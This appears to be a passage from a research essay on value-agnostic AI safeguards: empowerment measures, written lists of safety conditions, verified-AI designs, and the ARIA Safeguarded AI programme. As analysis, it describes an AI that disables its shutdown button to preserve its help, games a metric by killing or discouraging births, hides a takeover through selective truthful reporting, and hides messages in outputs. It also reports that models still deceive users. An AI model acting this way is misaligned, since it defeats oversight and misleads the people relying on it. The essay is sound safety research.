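The designer can make most of these choices in advance, as lawmakers set a speed limit, but will find it harder to decide which beings count and which goals belong on the list.

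Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human. One problem follows directly from their formula. Every person with limited power adds a positive amount to the sum, which lowers P. If Ann and Ben have one bit of power each, P is 0, but with Ann alone it would be 1. If the AI removes the dead from the sum, it can therefore raise P by killing Ben. The designer can prevent this by keeping the dead in the sum with no power. But if people join the sum at birth, each birth lowers P, so the AI has a reason to discourage births. If people born after the AI is switched on are left out of the sum, the measure doesn't protect them.

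The list of goals matters even more. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the results by dividing some goals into many more variations than others. Suppose it contains 1,000 goals about the colour of a person's house and ten about where they live, whom they marry and what work they do. If the person could reach all 1,010 goals, taking away those ten would lower their measured power by 0.014 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an AI can exploit the choice of its own list.

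One solution would be to weight the goals by how plausible or important they are, but that requires information about what people want. Heitzig and Potham mention weights and suggest that an AI could gradually learn which goals people actually have. The more the AI relies on what it has learned, the more it resembles an ordinary assistant that can be wrong about human values.

The other solution they consider is to make every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. But each useless switch on the board doubles the number of goals, so the measure has the same defect as empowerment. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham had rejected a version of this idea as too specific for complex environments, partly because the results would change if the AI described the same world in finer detail. An AI has to learn which details matter to people. For example, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues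 observe that people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust lies.

So the measure is value-agnostic in use only if people can write a reasonable list of goals beforehand. This is easier than writing a complete theory of the good, because the list can include goals that conflict or that most people dislike. An AI that learns the list from human writing can get it roughly right without learning which goals are best. But if the list is wrong about which differences matter, the measure can miss almost any loss.

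### How large a fall would be a catastrophe

Heitzig and Potham propose a test for whether an action is permissible, which is the closest they come to defining a catastrophe. The AI may take an action if it expects long-term human power to be at least as high afterwards as it would be if total power stayed at its present level forever. This prohibits any expected decline, whether or not it is catastrophic. It may also leave the AI with no permissible action. If an asteroid is about to hit and the AI can save only half of humanity, every available action, including the rescue, leads to a decline.

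A test for catastrophe would need a larger threshold, and very different events can lower P by the same number of bits. Suppose eight billion people can each choose freely among 1,024 goals, which gives them 10 bits each, and that ξ is 1. P falls by 5 bits if everyone's choice shrinks to 32 goals, or if about 240 million people lose all their choices and everyone else keeps theirs. If ξ is 2, the first event is equivalent to only about 8 million people losing all their choices. The designer who sets ξ decides how many people's complete loss of freedom is as bad as a partial loss for everybody, much as California's legislators in effect set an exchange rate between casualties and dollars.

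The designer can choose ξ and the threshold once for the AI to apply, but neither number is meaningful without the list of goals. If the list includes the 1,000 colours of paint, everyone could lose their say over where they live and work while P stays far from the threshold.

The permissibility test uses the present level of human power as its baseline, so its standard falls after each loss, like the benchmark in Greaves's formula. Heitzig and Potham mention a fixed baseline as an alternative, which would prevent this. But after a war that the AI did not cause, human power might be so far below the fixed baseline that no action could meet the standard.

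### Giving up control willingly

Many people would like to hand over some decisions. If Ann lets an AI manage her savings and can take back control whenever she likes, she may lose no power, because the measure depends on what she could achieve if she tried. If she can never take back control, her power falls, even if she agreed to the arrangement.

Heitzig and Potham examine an extreme case, a pill that would put a person in a permanent coma. Owning the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person could otherwise reach the equivalent of 100 goals and γᵣ is 0.99, the AI gives them the pill only if the chance that they will take it is below about one in a million at each step.

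This may be the right answer for a coma, but the same reasoning applies to choices that people may have good reasons to make, such as taking a lifelong vow or signing a treaty that binds their country. Zhao, commenting on the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives the example of someone who wants to die but cannot, and who feels worse and worse. He concludes that maximising human empowerment is not safe, and that an AI has to balance it against what people want.

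The AI also treats its own help as something people should not give up. In another of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person has one button that pauses the AI and another that destroys it. The AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently deprive people of its help. If it thinks people depend on it heavily or will pause it too often, it disables both. This would alarm a designer who wanted a backup in case the AI's goals were wrong, because people would need the buttons most if the AI were mistaken about how helpful it is.

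As in a rule against extinction, ignoring consent helps because nobody has to judge whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them. An AI also can't improve its score just by convincing people to want less, because the list includes goals they might have as well as their current ones.

But the measure doesn't protect people from giving up power that they could take back but never do. If everyone relied on AI for every important decision, and the AI would stop if anyone asked, the measure might stay high for centuries even though people no longer decided anything important. Bostrom wanted people to keep both their options and the wisdom to use them, but the measure includes people's judgement only so far as it helps them reach a given goal.

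Dependence on the AI can even increase the score. The AI includes its own future help when it calculates what people could achieve, so people who can do nothing without it may still score high. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that, at some small rate, it might stop working or start working against people. It would then have a reason to keep them able to manage alone. How much independence this preserves depends on the rate the designer chooses.

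### Wide options and terrible lives

Heitzig and Potham's axioms include neutrality between goals, which means that a person's power depends on how attainable their goals are and not on what those goals are. The AI therefore doesn't have to judge people's aims, but escaping from agony counts no more than any other goal.

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a person's life, and one of them is whether they are in severe pain. Each goal specifies all ten, so there are 1,024 goals, and someone who controls every fact has 10 bits of power. If an AI keeps them in pain permanently, they can still reach 512 goals, so they lose one bit. They would lose the same amount if the AI instead fixed the colour of their bedroom walls. If the AI kept them in pain but gave them control over two new facts, however trivial, they would have 11 bits, which would count as an improvement.

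Suffering usually makes people worse at everything else, as Turner argued about traumatic events, and the measure would count that loss. It would miss pain that comes and goes without affecting what a person can do, and pain whose effects the AI offsets with extra help. Dai's objection to Turner's penalty therefore applies here too, although this measure does count the fact that the person can no longer choose to be free of pain.

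Giving extra weight to freedom from pain would have the same drawback as with Turner's penalty, since the AI would have to recognise suffering. The designer would also have to think of what else deserves extra weight, such as being able to leave a place or speak to one's family. Heitzig and Potham had hoped to avoid such a list of "fundamental capabilities" because it is difficult to compile.

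## A written list of conditions that must hold

Some researchers accept the kind of list that Heitzig and Potham hoped to avoid. They would have people write down a limited set of conditions, such as the air staying breathable, and have an AI check its plans against them without knowing anything else about what people value. California's thresholds for casualties and property damage are a very short list of this kind.

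The writer of such a list has to replace value words with factual ones. Greaves noted that the writer relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter. The list could require, for example, that the loss be irreversible or come from badly managed new technology. Each requirement makes the definition more informative but also narrower and more complicated. Greaves knows of no purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe except those based on extinction.

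She doubts that researchers need one. People with different values will disagree either about which events are catastrophes or about how bad the catastrophes are, and she doesn't think either disagreement is clearly better for discussion. For a safeguard, though, disagreement about how bad they are is much better, because an AI can follow a list that everyone accepts even if people never agree on how bad it would be to break it.

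### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The researcher David Dalrymple proposed a list of this kind in 2022. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he imagined that people and AI systems would first build a world model, a formal description of how the world works that contains no preferences. People would then choose features of possible futures in that model and score each one at zero or below. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" makes two claims about these features:

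- There is a set of features, simple enough for people to understand, such that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe if all of them stay near zero.
- An AI could very probably keep them there with technology that is within reach.

"Deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden. Without the second claim the hypothesis would be trivial, because a list that forbids every action would also prevent the AI from causing catastrophes. Shah argued that no value-agnostic impact measure could be both safe and useful.

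Dalrymple was optimistic because the list could fall anywhere between two very different standards:

everything people would endorse after ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Q is the property that the list describes, and each arrow means "implies". The gap between the two ends is enormous, so he found it plausible that some property within it has a fairly simple description. But the right-hand end rules out only extinction. Q must also rule out permanent tyranny and permanent collapse, so many of the simple properties in the gap would be too weak.

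Dalrymple wanted Q to limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He pointed out that written laws have greatly reduced harm. That is encouraging, although legislators and judges keep correcting the law, and few people search hard for the most harmful thing that is still legal.

Dalrymple's best candidate for Q used "boundaries", an idea that Critch and Scott Garrabrant were trying to formalise. A person's boundary separates what is inside them from what is outside, roughly as skin does. The mathematical version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside must pass. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple's view that conditions on boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics without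 much ethics. They probably could not prevent deaths from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* explains that the AI would not have to value humans for their own sake.

A list meant for catastrophes can reasonably leave out cancer. Manipulation is a more serious difficulty, because every conversation also crosses a boundary. A news report and a campaign of manipulation both reach people through their eyes and ears, so the designer needs some distinction besides the boundary to allow one and forbid the other.

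### How an AI would use the list

Dalrymple and colleagues developed the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design, a world model predicts what would follow from the AI's actions. A safety specification states the conditions and gives each policy, or way of choosing actions, a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability that the conditions hold. A verifier calculates that score or proves a limit on it, and the AI may act only if the result falls in a permitted range.

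The AI that writes the plan and the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, and people can read the whole program.

A proof about a world model is only as good as the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

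(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a guarantee has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each day, it has only about a 69% chance of holding for a year. People are especially hard to model, but the model can include a range of things they might do, and the plan must then be safe in every case. The AI then needs to know what people can do, but not what they want.

The specification could still depend on human values. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are near the middle, and a complete description of everything humans might want is at the top. The paper also offers a definition of harm, presented only as a starting point. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and an event causes harm if its outcome falls below a default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For example,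 if the default is 0.6, a medical treatment that leads to 0.4 is harmful if another treatment would have led to 0.7. This definition depends on value judgments because somebody has to supply the utilities.

### A condition on the air

Oxygen is an easier case. In an invented example, designers require the oxygen in outdoor air to stay between 95% and 105% of its present local level, wherever people live, for the next 50 years. In Dalrymple's format the feature could be

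f = −max(0, 0.95 − low, high − 1.05)

Here low and high are the lowest and highest levels the oxygen reaches, as fractions of the present level. If the oxygen stays within the range, f is 0. If it falls to 80% in one city, f is −0.15. No plan can score above 0, so once the oxygen is within the range, the AI gains nothing by controlling the air more tightly. For this reason, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires every specification to have a level at which it is completely satisfied.

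The designers use local levels because a single worldwide range would cause a false alarm. A breath of air in La Paz, high in the Andes, contains about a third less oxygen than one at sea level, so La Paz would already count as a disaster under a limit that suits a coastal city.

The designers also have to say how certain the AI must be. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For example, the designers might allow a plan to raise the chance of leaving the range by at most one in a million. The AI would then not be held responsible for a volcanic eruption it did not cause.

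People used their values to choose the percentages, the 50 years and the one in a million, but the AI can apply all these numbers without knowing those values.

The condition also covers very little. An AI could fill a city with nerve gas and leave the oxygen level almost unchanged. The designers could list known poisons, but the AI might invent a new one. A better condition would limit how many people may die from anything the AI releases into the air. Applying it takes detailed knowledge of human cells, which is still factual knowledge. But a gas that made everyone permanently docile would still meet this condition, because it would kill nobody.

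### A condition against deception

Suppose the designers also want people not to be deceived about their situation, so that an AI can't take over the world and hide it. They could forbid the AI to make false statements, but it could still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. The rule would also prohibit writing a novel or helping to plan a surprise party.

The list could instead require people's beliefs to be accurate. But everyone has many false beliefs, and most of them don't matter. Most people can safely be wrong about the population of Belgium, but not about who controls the army. Deciding which beliefs matter requires knowing what people care about. The AI would also have to find out what people believe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar difficulty in proving that an AI never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, since nobody can reliably read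 beliefs out of such a system.

Designers can still write narrower conditions. For example, the number on an operator's screen must match the number that the sensor recorded, and the AI must not alter a specified set of public archives. An AI could apply these conditions without knowing why honesty matters, and they would stop some crude ways of hiding a takeover. They wouldn't stop the AI from misleading people by putting reassuring numbers on the first page of a report and alarming ones on page 400.

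*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes writing the rules in formal logic and letting a neural network learn the difficult concepts in them. A network could learn what "deceived" means from thousands of examples. The list would then be short and readable, but that meaning would depend on a learned model of human judgement, which Turner wanted to keep out of the safeguard.

### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

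Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can be complete. He uses two quantities from information theory. H(O) is the entropy of harm, which measures how uncertain someone would be about whether a situation is harmful if they had no specification. I(O;I) is the mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. His theorem is

I(O;I) < H(O)

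so some uncertainty always remains. The proof sketch has two steps. First, what counts as harm is settled outside the system, so it contains information that the specification lacks. Second, a perfect specification would determine completely what counts as harm. These can't both be true, so no specification is perfect.

The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to show. A fact can originate outside a system and still be copied into it in full. If there were only four possible situations and people judged two of them harmful, a table with four rows would remove all the uncertainty. Young's examples are more persuasive than his proof. Despite thousands of years of medical ethics, doctors still disagree about whether to treat five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient first.

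Part of his argument does depend on such disagreement. He defines the "semantic entropy" of a concept as a measure of how widely its meaning varies between people. The entropy is 1 bit if half of them understand a word one way and half another, about 0.08 bits if 99% agree, and zero if everyone agrees. He conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when the entropy is above zero. "Harm" has high entropy, while "no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain" has very little, which designers can remove by stating how to treat borderline cases. "Meaningful human influence" is closer to "harm", so the conjecture is a bigger problem for conditions against tyranny than for conditions against extinction.

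A safeguard also doesn't need a complete specification. It needs conditions that no catastrophe satisfies, and it can tolerate some false alarms. Young proposes measuring safety by the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) and regards a system with a lower ratio as more dangerous. Suppose that an AI has 1,000 possible plans, ten of which are catastrophic, and that designers are choosing between two lists:

| List | Catastrophic plans allowed | Harmless plans forbidden | Young's ratio |
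|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 of 10 | 190 of 990 | 0.29 |
| Narrow | 1 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 0.86 |

The narrow list classifies 999 plans correctly, a much better ratio than the broad list's, but it allows a catastrophe. The broad list prevents all ten catastrophes and still leaves the AI 800 plans to choose from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls conditions like those on the broad list "conservative", meaning they are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

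Young's warning about unfamiliar situations does apply to catastrophes. A system may encounter something its specification has no terms for, such as Young's example of an AI whose mental states lie outside human concepts. People can write broad conditions to guard against dangers they have imagined, but they may not know how broad a condition must be to cover dangers they haven't imagined.

### Acceptable and unacceptable failures

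Matthew Barnett, another AI safety researcher, argues that designers can't even separate bad failures from tolerable ones without assumptions about human values. He builds on Christiano's notion of unacceptable behaviour, which Christiano leaves users to define for their own situation. For example, someone training a self-driving car might decide that a crash is tragic but acceptable, while deliberately covering one up is unacceptable, even though the crash may do far more physical damage.

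Barnett's main example is a spacecraft that learns to land on a pad. In training, every landing pad is painted red. In real use, flags mark the pad and a distant crater is red, so the craft may fly into the crater. It could not have learned from its training whether the paint or the flags mattered. People would choose the flags because of what they think a landing pad is for, and Barnett concludes that the craft needs information about their preferences if it is to fail only in acceptable ways.

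This argument is strong against rules that an AI learns from examples but weaker against a written list, since the designers can write "flags". One reader of Barnett's argument described a system that predicts the result of each action, checks the prediction with a hand-written test, and shuts down if the prediction fails. If the test forbids landing on anything blue, the craft will avoid an astronaut in a blue spacesuit even if none appeared in its training, but it would still land on an astronaut in white.

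Barnett is right that deciding what counts as a catastrophe requires values, but a designer can make that decision in advance. His problem returns when the AI has to learn a word on the list from examples. A network that has learned "deceived" from present-day cases may have learned some other feature that accompanies deception in those cases, and nobody would find out until one occurred without the other.

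Another commenter tentatively suggested that designers might have to choose two of three things: an AI with large effects, no need to specify the concepts it uses to describe the world, and almost no assumptions about human values. Dalrymple's approach gives up the second, so people do an enormous amount of work on the world model to let the AI have large effects while knowing little about what humans want.

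### Whether an incomplete list is good enough

*Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises the objection that no finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. A short rule can cover endless cases, but an AI searching for the best plan can find catastrophic ones that the rules still permit. Suppose one in a million of the plans that a list permits is catastrophic. An AI that picked a permitted plan at random would almost never cause a catastrophe. An AI that compared ten million permitted plans would find about ten catastrophic ones, and if those best served its goal, it would choose one of them.

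Designers can look for gaps in the list before the AI finds them. In his 2022 post, Dalrymple proposed using AI services to invent futures that satisfy every condition on the list but that people would strongly disapprove of. People would then add conditions to exclude those futures. This method uses human values to write the list but not to apply it. It works as long as the services find the gaps before the AI does, which is less likely if the AI is much more capable than the services.

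Designers can also limit the AI's choice of answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dalrymple described asking a confined superintelligence only for answers that it can prove are unique. If people want a protective mask, they specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape. Only one design satisfies them all, so the AI can't hide a message in it. He would use the method only where people can reliably check the description of what counts as a hazard. He estimates that tasks suited to unique answers produce 5–12% of GDP, which is a lot, but far less than people hope to get from AI.

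A time limit helps too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. People could correct the list during that period. The conditions would also have to cover effects that arrive after the deadline, as with a 30-year rule against extinction.

An incomplete list therefore seems good enough for an AI that designs masks or manages a power grid for a month. It is a poor safeguard on its own for an AI that makes open-ended plans for the whole world, because such an AI has the most plans to search and the consequences of those plans are the least familiar. The missing conditions would also tend to be the ones about freedom and deception, which are the hardest to write.

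### The programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main attempt to build these tools. *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple directed it until Ammann took over. It originally aimed to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check the AI's outputs against a specification. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on this is less likely.

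The programme has also narrowed its applications. In November 2025 it cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes his leading idea for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Conditions for a firewall are much easier to write than those for existential safety, so a successful firewall would be more evidence about the verifier than about Dalrymple's hypothesis. In the podcast interview he said that the work on world models was still almost entirely theoretical and that useful tools were due at the end of 2027.

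Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She also notes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk. The programme has sought research on how the people affected could make those choices together.

Dalrymple has become more hopeful about AI that does understand values. In *Dialogue*, a January 2026 exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he argued that recent language models have grasped what it means to be good and do more than imitate human opinions. He told Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that natural language is the best way to tell such models how to behave. In *Dialogue*, Alfour replied that neither humans nor language models have discovered such a general concept of goodness, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar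 situations. Dalrymple agreed that the models still often try to deceive their users. A model can evidently understand that deception is wrong and still deceive, which is one of the failures Turner wanted a value-agnostic backup to catch.
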